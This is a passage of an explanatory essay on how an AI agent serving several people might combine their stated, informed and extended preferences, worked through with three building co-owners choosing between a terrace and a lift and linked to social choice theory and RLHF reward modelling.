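# Stated, informed and extended preferences in AI systems that serve several people

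## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent that acts for several people at once needs an input from each of them and an aggregation rule, which turns those inputs into one ranking of the options. The input can be a person's stated preferences, which are what she says she wants, or her informed preferences, which are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. People often disagree in both kinds of preference, so the agent has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Economists and philosophers debated how to do this long before such agents existed. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* and earlier works, proposed using extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. The philosopher John Broome replied in *A cause of preference is not an object of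 preference* (1993) that this proposal rests on an error.

A small case makes the problem concrete. Ana, Ben and Chloe jointly own a building, and an agent manages their shared fund. It can spend the money on a roof terrace or on a lift, or leave it in the bank. These are the three owners' utilities, with higher numbers for options they like more:

| | Terrace | Lift | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
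| Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe, as stated | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chloe, informed | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Ana and Ben have their facts right, so each needs only one row. Chloe told the agent she wants the terrace most. She does not know it would be above her bedroom, and if she did, she would put the lift first.

Companies are already putting language models into shared work of this kind. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks with several users whose aims conflict. They describe the agent's job as choosing, among the permitted actions, the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

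$$\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$$

$U_i$ is the utility of user *i*, and $w_i$ is a priority weight that somebody outside the model supplies. Yang and colleagues fixed both in advance for their tests. For example, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's, while all users have equal weight in a meeting-scheduling task. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. *Harness-MU* (2026), another design for agents with several users, gives precedence to the core goals of the users with the highest authority.

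A chain of command does not help when three owners have equal standing. Equal weights, with $w_i = 1$ for each owner, seem the obvious choice, but what the utilities measure determines whether "equal" means anything.

### Utility from lotteries

A preference is a comparison someone makes from her own point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its basic form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". Suppose Ana tells the AI agent only that she ranks the terrace above the lift and the lift above the bank. Any three descending numbers can represent that ranking, such as 1, 0.4 and 0, or 100, 99 and 0. The ranking doesn't show whether the lift is nearly as good for her as the terrace or barely better than the bank.

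Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to fill that gap with lotteries. The agent offers Ana a choice between the lift for certain and a gamble that yields the terrace with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the money in the bank. If *p* is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0 she keeps the lift. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, and for Ana that point is 40%. If the terrace has utility 1 and the bank 0, the lift must have the same utility as the gamble that she finds equally good:

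$$u(\text{lift}) = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$$

Ben's 0.2 for the terrace comes from the same kind of question. He is indifferent between the terrace for certain and a 20% chance of the lift and an 80% chance of the bank. Given her current beliefs, Chloe would swap the lift for an even chance of the terrace or the bank.

The method assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, which is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over gambles can be represented this way if they meet a few conditions. Two of these, both of which real people may violate, are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she ranks the terrace at least as high as the lift, and the lift at least as high as the bank, she ranks the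 terrace at least as high as the bank.

Ana's answers fix less than the table might suggest. The agent chose the 1 and the 0; she did not. It could equally have given the terrace 5 and the bank 1, and then the lift would have had to get 2.6, because 2.6 is 40% of the way from 1 to 5. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences over lotteries, then so does

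$$u' = a \cdot u + b$$

for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Changing *b* moves the zero point and changing *a* alters the size of the unit, and Ana would answer every question about gambles exactly as before.

The agent sets the zero and unit separately for each person, so a 1 for both Ana and Ben in the table means only that each has a favourite. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), two people rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order as holiday destinations, and both are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. The same utilities can represent both people's preferences even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of three poor options. Asking them about more lotteries would not reveal the difference.

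### Comparing levels and comparing units

Claims that compare one person's well-being with another's are of two kinds, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) illustrates both. A level comparison compares how well off two people are, as in the claim that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. A unit comparison compares the sizes of differences in well-being, as in the claim that the gap between the queen and the slave was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and a child who does not. For the owners, "Ana with the terrace is better off than Ben with the terrace" is a level comparison, and "Ana gains more than Ben loses if the agent builds the terrace and not the lift" is a unit comparison.

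Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that different aggregation rules need different comparisons. A utilitarian adds up utilities, so she needs a common unit but not a common zero. The maximin rule, which Harsanyi takes from the political philosopher John Rawls, favours the option under which the worst-off person does best. Applying it to utilities requires comparing people's levels of utility to find who is worst off, but not comparing the sizes of their gains.

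Both rules can be tried on the owners' stated utilities. The terrace gets a total of 2.2 and the lift 1.9. Doubling Ben's numbers to 0.4, 2 and 0 represents his preferences just as well, but the terrace then gets 2.4 and the lift 2.9, so the lift wins even though nobody's preferences have changed. Giving Ben a weight of 2 in the formula of Yang and colleagues has the same effect as doubling his utilities. So "count everyone equally" is a definite instruction to an agent that adds up utilities only once something has settled how large Ben's unit is relative to Ana's.

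Maximin's choice depends on where each person's zero is set. In the table, the terrace leaves Ben at 0.2, while the lift leaves nobody below Ana's 0.4, so maximin selects the lift. Adding 1 to each of Ben's utilities again leaves his preferences unchanged, but it raises him to 1.2 with the terrace. Nobody is then below 1 with the terrace, so maximin selects it. The utilitarian choice stays the same, because the added 1 raises all three totals equally.

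Harsanyi shows that anyone who accepts lottery utilities and level comparisons must also accept unit comparisons. Suppose the agent learned that Ana and Ben are equally well off if the money stays in the bank, and that Ana with the terrace is as well off as Ben with the lift. Then, compared with leaving the money in the bank, Ana gains as much from the terrace as Ben does from the lift. Their lottery utilities already measure their other gains relative to these, so the agent could compare any gain of Ana's with any gain of Ben's. But an agent that knew how all their gains compared might still not know which of them was better off to begin with.

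Most everyday comparisons concern units. Harsanyi's example is a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which he would like to give to the friend who would enjoy it most.

Even within her own life, Ana's 0.4 may not accurately measure how much good the lift would do her, because it comes from her attitude to a gamble and may partly reflect how she feels about gambling. If she is cautious, she will want a fairly high chance of the terrace before she gives up a certain lift, and 0.4 will overstate the good the lift would do her. Kenneth Arrow and Rawls both objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance, but Harsanyi rejected this objection. The assumption that ratios of differences in lottery utility match ratios of differences in well-being is called Bernoulli's hypothesis, and Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, report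 that it remains contested.

### The preference-satisfaction theory of well-being

The use of preferences as inputs often rests on the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, according to which a life goes better for someone to the extent that it satisfies her preferences. The simplest version takes those preferences as they are, and Greaves and Lederman set out the standard objections to it. Someone may prefer to give to charity, which does not obviously make her own life better. Her preferences may be circular, so that she prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Or she may be mistaken, like a man who prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly thinks he would otherwise miss his train. Supporters of the theory therefore usually count only preferences about the person's own life, and only those she would have if she were rational and informed. *A defence of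 informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that philosophers and welfare economists are justified in relying on this version.

The theory is attractive to anyone designing an agent because it makes Ana the authority on her own good. But it also makes comparison between people hard. Ana's and Ben's preferences each give a list of the three uses of the fund, ordered by how good they are for that person. Their preferences among lotteries show how far apart the entries on each list are, but no entry on Ana's list has a fixed place on Ben's. A preference-satisfaction theorist has only these lists to work with, while supporters of rival theories can appeal to something else. A hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists in pleasure, could look for similar brain states in the two of them. Someone who thinks that it consists in goods such as friendship and accomplishment could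 check how much of each they have.

Some accept the consequence. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, uses "ordinalism" for the view that all information about people's well-being must come from their preferences, and he observes that most ordinalists think their view rules out comparisons between people. Giving up these comparisons would be a serious loss. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a man who donates five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region because he believes the child will gain far more than he loses. Without comparisons between people, his belief cannot be true. The loss is just as serious for the agent with the fund, which could then use neither the utilitarian sum nor maximin.

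### Informed preferences and extended preferences

Harsanyi's solution keeps the theory but changes the preferences it uses, in two ways that are easy to confuse. He considers what people would prefer if they were informed, and he includes their preferences about a wider range of things.

Information matters because people make mistakes about what will serve them. Harsanyi describes a man, Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medication B because he falsely believes it is the best treatment. Medication A is the best one, and B would do almost nothing for him. Ron's actual preference, shown in his words and choices, is for B. His informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. In earlier writings Harsanyi called informed preferences "true preferences". Chloe is in Ron's position. When she learns where the terrace would go,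 her preferences change, but they are still about the same three uses of the fund and her own life in each case.

An extended preference is a preference between two extended alternatives, each of which pairs a person with a situation. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Those are ordinary preferences, because Makena and Laurence each compare two meals while remaining the same person. Makena may also have an extended preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Matthew Adler calls such pairs "histories" in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*.

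Three owners and three uses of the fund give nine extended alternatives. One of them is being Ben with a lift, which includes having Ben's tastes and character. Ana has not considered this alternative if she only imagines herself, with her own tastes, riding in Ben's lift. Her hope that Ben gets his lift is not an extended preference either, because she is still Ana in the situation she hopes for. If she does rank all nine, she places Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's possible lives in a single order, which has the form of a level comparison. If she can also rank lotteries over these alternatives, her utilities for the alternatives have the form of unit comparisons too.

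Neither change brings the other with it. A person can have ordinary preferences with or without the facts, and the same goes for extended ones:

| | Stated | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Chloe, unaware of where the terrace would go, says that she prefers it to the lift. | Chloe, knowing that the terrace would sit above her bedroom, would prefer the lift. |
| **Extended** | Chloe, who hardly knows the other two, says that she would rather be Ana with a terrace than Ben with a lift. | Chloe, knowing everything relevant about both lives, would rather be Ben with a lift than Ana with a terrace. |

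The literature's terms can obscure this. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve contrasts extended preferences with "limited" ones, in which the person's situation varies while everything that determines how she would evaluate it stays fixed. He defines that fixed part by how she would judge after well-informed and ideally rational deliberation, so his limited preferences are already informed. His contrast is between the table's two rows, not between its columns.

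Harsanyi's proposal belongs in the lower right-hand cell. The person making the comparison asks which of two extended alternatives she would prefer, and Harsanyi specifies that satisfaction here means the degree to which a life satisfies informed preferences. Someone could accept the "informed" half of this without the "extended" half. They might agree that the agent should go by Chloe's informed preference for the lift, but deny that anyone's preferences about being Chloe or being Ana can settle how much that preference counts against Ana's wish for a terrace.

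## Combining what people say they want

The simplest agent uses the owners' preferences as they state them. For Chloe, it uses her stated row, which puts the terrace first, and ignores the fact she doesn't know. It still needs an aggregation rule, and three familiar ones are easy to apply here.

Majority rule compares options two at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer the terrace to the lift and Ben prefers the lift, so the terrace wins by 2 to 1. All three owners prefer either project to the bank. The Borda count uses each person's whole ranking. With three options, an owner's favourite gets 2 points, the second choice 1 and the last choice none. A utilitarian sum adds the owners' lottery utilities.

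| | Terrace | Lift | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Summed utilities | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0 |

The terrace comes first every time, though the rules draw on different information. Majority rule and the Borda count need only rankings. The sum needs the lottery utilities and, as the doubling of Ben's numbers showed, it also depends on the size of his unit. If *k* is that size relative to Ana's and Chloe's units, the totals are

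$$\text{terrace: } 2 + 0.2k \qquad \text{lift: } 0.9 + k$$

and the lift wins as soon as *k* exceeds 1.375. An agent that adds up the numbers as they stand has set *k* to 1. It has assumed that moving from the bank to a favourite project is worth exactly as much to Ben as to Ana or Chloe.

Rules based only on rankings do not use *k*, but they still fix an exchange rate between people. Under the Borda count, each place down a person's ranking is worth one point less, whoever the person is. If Ben gets the terrace instead of the lift, he falls from 1 to 0.2 on his own scale, while Chloe falls only from 1 to 0.5 on hers if she gets the lift instead of the terrace. Both lose one Borda point. Majority rule gives every owner one vote on each pair of options, however much she cares about the choice.

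### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority rule does not always give a ranking. Suppose Ana ranks the options terrace, lift, bank; Ben ranks them lift, bank, terrace; and Chloe ranks them bank, terrace, lift. Two of the three owners then prefer the terrace to the lift, two prefer the lift to the bank, and two prefer the bank to the terrace. These majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each owner's ranking is consistent.

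Borda points always give a ranking, but the order of two options can depend on which other options are listed. For example, the agent might have three quotes for the lift and replace the single lift in the owners' stated rankings with a separate option for each quote. Every owner ranks the three quotes where the single lift was, in the order A, B, C. With five options, the places are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The terrace gets 4 from Ana, 4 from Chloe and 1 from Ben, for a total of 9. The lift in quote A gets 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. The lift now wins, although none of the owners has changed their mind about whether a lift is better than a terrace.

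Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that faults of this kind are unavoidable for rules that use only rankings. His theorem, in its usual modern form, concerns five conditions:

- The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The answer is itself a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the joint ranking does too.
- The joint ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives).
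- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the joint ranking whatever the others think.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. Majority rule violates transitivity, as the cycle shows, and the Borda count violates Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives.

The theorem restricts an agent less than its reputation suggests. It applies to rules that must work for every combination of rankings, but the agent with the fund faces only one combination, in which the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. With only two options, majority rule meets all the theorem's conditions. It also avoids cycles when people's preferences have enough structure. For example, if the owners were deciding only how much to spend on a terrace, and each had an ideal amount and liked other amounts less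 the further they were from it, a majority cycle could not occur.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings, such as utilities derived from choices between lotteries. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that these utilities are not enough on their own, because Arrow's conditions still conflict if the joint ranking must stay the same whenever the zero or unit of someone's utility scale changes. An agent that adds up utilities to avoid Arrow's result therefore needs a reason for its choice of *k*, and the owners' stated preferences about their own lives do not provide one.

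### Misreporting

An agent that relies on what people say they want also gives them a reason to misreport it. Suppose Ben prefers the terrace to the bank but tells the agent the opposite. Under the Borda count, the terrace loses his 1 point and drops to 4, level with the lift. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the cheaper project and the lift is cheaper, Ben gets his favourite by lying.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that nearly every rule for picking a single winner from people's rankings can be manipulated. If a rule accepts all possible rankings and allows at least three options to win, then either one person is a dictator, who always gets her favourite among the options that can win, or there is some combination of rankings in which somebody does better by misreporting her own. A version of the result also applies when people report utilities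 instead of rankings.

"Some combination" is a weak claim, though, because a rule that can be manipulated in general may still leave nobody able to gain by lying in a particular case. Under majority rule, Ben already votes for the lift against the terrace, so he has nothing to gain by lying. If the agent adds up utilities and accepts only numbers from 0 to 1, Ben can lower his number for the terrace to 0, but it still wins by 2.0 to 1.9. He also has to know roughly what the others will report, or his lie may bring about the option he likes least. And the theorem covers only rules that leave nothing to chance. If an agent picked one owner at random and carried out her first choice, nobody would gain by lying, but there would be a one-in-three chance of a lift that two of the three owners rank below the terrace.

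### Reward models as voting rules

Developers of language models combine stated preferences on a far larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from the model they started with.

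The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response *x* has score *r(x)*, the probability that a person prefers *x* to *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's choices most probable.

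This formula uses the same *r* for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model therefore assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. That is harmless if people differ only because they sometimes make mistakes. But if Ana really wants a terrace and Ben really wants a lift, the fitting procedure treats their disagreement as noise around a shared preference, and the resulting scores are a compromise that nobody chose.

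The compromise turns out to be a familiar one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, go through the proof. At the best-fitting scores, the average win rate that the formula predicts for each response must equal the average win rate in the data, since otherwise a small change to that response's score would improve the fit. So for every *x*,

$$\text{observed win rate of } x = \text{average over } y \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

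The right-hand side increases with *r(x)*, so a response with a higher win rate against a randomly drawn rival must have a higher score. Ranking responses by this win rate is the Borda count. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. The underlying identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments.

The owners' case illustrates the equivalence. When their comparisons are pooled without names, the terrace beats a randomly chosen rival five times out of six, the lift four times out of six and the bank never. These rates are the Borda points divided by 6. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then follow the number of majority contests each response wins, which is 2 for the terrace, 1 for the lift and 0 for the bank.

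*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the Borda result to RLHF and works out some of its consequences. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but does not reach the reward model, such as who is answering. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it and the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2 units but loses four comparisons out of five.

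Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that more data of the same kind would not solve this, because even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the order of average utilities when the context is hidden. They also found that the learned scores do put responses in the right order when differences between people scatter the utilities of all responses in the same way. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because a few people care about the grant a great deal. Their paper also notes that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Ben did, when their answers are combined by a Borda count.

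Their remedy was to make the reward model output a spread of possible scores for each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, after removing the labels that distinguished the two. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One version of the new method, which scored each response near the bottom of its spread, cut this to 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The experiment shows that hidden disagreement can be detected, though here the disagreement was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values.

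Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should use voting theory to decide which people give feedback, what form the feedback takes and how to combine it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that reward models can score *y* above *x* even when every annotator prefers *x* to *y*, which cannot happen under the Borda count. The Borda equivalence rules this out only if the model can score each response independently. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the response, using one set of weights for all responses. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Changing the weights to put *x* above *y* also changes the gaps between many other pairs, so the weights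 that best fit the feedback overall sometimes put *y* above *x*.

The theorem proves that bad cases exist but does not show how common they are. Changing the training objective is not enough to remove them, because the theorem covers a broad family of objectives. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the failure to richer kinds of reward model. An algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) produces fewer violations of unanimity than the Bradley–Terry method does with weighted sums. It also produces fewer violations of a condition that requires the scores to follow the majority whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

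Near-copies are a worse problem here than with the three lift quotes, because a language model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. The lists of responses that people compare therefore contain many near-copies, and the learned scores depend partly on how many copies of each answer are included. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to a response when many others are similar to it. The correction works once somebody has decided how to measure similarity, which is easy for three quotes for the same lift but harder for two pieces of advice that overlap.

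### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad a rule's choices can be, rather than only whether the rule breaks a condition. It defines the distortion of a training method as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility that was possible.

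In their model each user *i* has her own utilities $u_i$, all between 0 and 1, and her own Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } x \text{ to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (u_i(x) - u_i(y))}}$$

The number *β*, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose what they like better. Gölz and colleagues look at a single prompt and let the number of users grow without limit. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

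$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. To get a feel for the size of this, they suppose that a user picks her worst option over her best 1% of the time. Then *β* is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

Their proof uses a population whose comparisons look random. With *β* at 4.6, suppose that about 19% of users have utility 1 for response *a* and 0 for everything else, while the rest have utility 0 for *a* and 0.1 for every other response. The first group chooses *a* 99% of the time. The second group's preference against *a* is so weak that they still choose it about 39% of the time, and overall *a* wins half of its comparisons. All the other responses also win half of theirs, so the data don't distinguish *a* from the rest. Yet its average utility is about 0.19, against 0.08 for any other response.

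The bound gets worse as *β* grows and answers become more reliable, because a person who always picks the option she prefers gives the same answer whether she cares a lot or hardly at all. Strength of preference can be inferred only from people's occasional slips.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound exactly. It uses no scores and looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. For the owners' stated rankings, it always picks the terrace, which beats both alternatives. In the Condorcet cycle, it gives each of the three options a one-third chance.

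RLHF does less well. If the trained model can move any distance from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 when *β* is 4.6, and for large *β* it can be about twice the distortion of Nash learning. In practice, the model has to stay close to the starting model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Most users love *c*, mildly like *a* and have no use for *b*, while a tiny minority loves *b*. Nearly all the comparisons set *a* or *b* against *c*. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes give *b* slightly more wins than *a*, so *b* gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never produces *c*, training can do little except shift the model toward *a* or *b*, and the higher score shifts it toward *b*.

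*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, 2026) is a more reassuring follow-up to this result. It traces the exponential loss in that example to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model produces. When the two have the same distribution, the distortion of a version of RLHF with capped rewards grows only in proportion to *β*, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch, so it matters a good deal where developers get their comparisons. Distortion does not measure how utility is distributed, and a high average can still leave some users with very little.

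Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took up that problem in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method gives users different mixtures of responses depending on which groups they belong to, and extends the optimal bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if groups overlap. They tested it on data from 3,369 people who had rated four coffees. They gave the method one simulated comparison per person, then measured how well each group fared using ratings from people outside the training data. In the worst-off of six groups, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method, 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning did worse than random serving for the worst-off group because it raised average welfare across the population while lowering it for several groups.

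These distortions are far below the theoretical worst cases, which suggests that ordinary disagreements about coffee are much milder than those in the proofs. The study is exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. Its main advantage is that a chatbot can give each user a different answer. The agent with the building fund cannot do this, because Ben cannot have a lift while Ana and Chloe have a terrace and no lift.

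In other respects the owners' agent is better off than a developer with anonymous data, because it can link each answer to an owner and ask her as many questions as she is willing to answer. This matters because most of the loss in these theorems comes from asking each person too few questions. Gölz and colleagues note that with enough answers from one person, the Bradley–Terry method recovers her utilities up to a constant. Halpern and colleagues report that even two comparisons from each annotator can be enough, under some assumptions about the population, to work out how preferences are distributed.

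The remaining issue is how to compare people, since the distortion results assume a common scale. Brodkey and colleagues get theirs by rescaling everyone's ratings and treating them as utilities. In the theory, the scale comes from *β*, which is the same for everyone, so under the formula, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. Suppose Ana picks the terrace over the lift every time the agent asks, while Ben picks the lift seven times out of ten. The formula then gives Ana the larger difference in utility. She may care more than Ben does, or she may be a more careful person who dislikes contradicting herself. Her answers alone are not enough to tell which.

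### What stated preferences have in their favour

Still, stated preferences have the practical advantage that the agent can record them. It can show Ana its record that she ranks the terrace first and would give up a guaranteed lift for a gamble on the terrace once the chance of getting it passes 40%, and she can confirm or correct this. If she changes her mind next month, she can give a new answer and the agent can rerun the calculation. The others can check the result too. Ben may dislike losing by 2 to 1, but he can count the votes himself. If the agent has added up utilities instead, he can see that it set *k* to 1 and object.

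Anyone who has to hold an agent to account will want it to rely on what people say they want. If the agent misreports what Ana said, she can refute the report by pointing to her actual words. But if it reports what she would say under other conditions, her disagreement is only one more piece of evidence, which the agent might discount.

Pooled training loses most of this advantage. Once a reward model has been trained on thousands of anonymous comparisons, an annotator cannot find her own answers in it or withdraw one. Agents have the advantage when they keep each person's answers separate and show how they reached their decisions.

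Checking is also limited to catching mistakes about what a person said. If the agent read Chloe's ranking back to her, she would confirm it, and the agent would still build a terrace above her bedroom.

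## What a person would want if fully informed

If the agent uses Chloe's informed preferences instead of her stated ones, only her row changes. The terrace falls from 1 to 0.4 and the lift rises from 0.5 to 1, which reverses the outcome.

| | Terrace | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Summed utilities, Chloe as stated | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Summed utilities, Chloe informed | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Borda points, Chloe as stated | 5 | 4 |
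| Borda points, Chloe informed | 4 | 5 |

Majority rule gives the same result, because Chloe joins Ben and the lift now beats the terrace by 2 to 1. Her new numbers also make the sum less sensitive to the size of Ben's unit. With *k* as before, the totals are

$$\text{terrace: } 1.4 + 0.2k \qquad \text{lift: } 1.4 + k$$

so the lift wins whatever positive value *k* has. The agent still has to compare Ana with the other two, though. If a unit of her utility were worth more than about 2.33 units of theirs, the terrace would win again. Knowing more about the options can change which comparisons between people matter, but it cannot supply them.

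Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of informed preferences to two intuitions: that a person's good must have some link to what motivates her, and that her motivations are a better guide when she has the facts than when she is mistaken. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that ignorance can also keep people from wanting what would be good for them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it.

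### Manifest and true preferences

An essay by Harsanyi, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), tries to respect both intuitions. Harsanyi starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy: the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be her own wants and preferences. This seems to leave no room for people wanting things that are bad for them. A hedonist can call a want irrational if its object would bring no pleasure, but Harsanyi has ruled out any standard of that kind. He answers that when someone wants what is bad for her, what she is trying to get conflicts with her own deeper preferences. Chloe's wish for a terrace, for example, conflicts with her own wish to sleep.

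He therefore distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing emotion that hinders rational choice. True preferences, which he later called informed, are the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

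Each condition deals with a different kind of mistake. Chloe lacks a fact. Ben might have all the figures for the lift's running costs but add them up wrongly. Ana might have the right total but be so angry after a quarrel with Ben that she would vote against anything he wanted.

### Antisocial preferences

Ana's anger will pass, but malice can survive full information and careful thought. Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum even when they are someone's true preferences. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

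Correcting Chloe's mistake serves her, but the agent would ignore Ben's malice for a moral reason, since doing so would not serve Ben as he sees it. Suppose 0.3 of Ben's utility of 1 for the lift came from the pleasure of seeing Ana lose her terrace. An agent that followed Harsanyi would count only the remaining 0.7, and the lift would still win by 2.1 to 1.6. Asking Ben about lotteries would reveal only the total of 1, so the agent would need another way to find out how much of it was spite.

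It would also need a criterion for which preferences to exclude. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They deny that the second wish matters more merely because it is stronger. Mr A may sincerely mean well by Ms B, so his wish is not clearly on Harsanyi's list. Supporters of the preference-satisfaction theory could exclude it anyway, since they usually count only preferences about a person's own life. But that restriction might not exclude Ben's enjoyment of Ana's disappointment, because the enjoyment is part of Ben's life. Harsanyi regrets that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had earlier tried to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests, gave no clear criterion for doing so, but Harsanyi doesn't offer one either.

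### What the informed self wants, and what she would advise

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked what a person would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts. Brandt would call Chloe's desire for a terrace irrational if it would fade as she pictured the footsteps above her bed. He included only facts available to the science of the person's day. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate, quotes Loeb's objection that a person's good would then depend implausibly on when she lived. For example, a lifelong smoker who died before anyone discovered that smoking was harmful could not have learned of the harm through Brandt's therapy.

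Asking what the informed person would want for herself has another drawback, because ignorance gives people needs that their informed selves lack. The LessWrong forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film but does not know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the time, but her fully informed self already knows it and has no desire to look it up.

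Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids this by defining a person's good as what her informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. The informed self becomes an adviser who knows everything about her less informed client. Rosati (1995) named accounts of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

Both questions have the same answer for the three uses of the fund. The answers can differ if the owners add a fourth option, such as paying for a survey of how much noise the terrace would make. An informed Chloe would not want the survey for herself, because she would already know the result, but she might well recommend it to the actual Chloe. Railton's version also handles desires that only an informed person could have. A fully informed Ana might want to spend her evenings on engineering problems that the actual Ana could not follow, but that would be no reason for the agent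 to buy the actual Ana the textbooks.

### Correcting mistakes and correcting values

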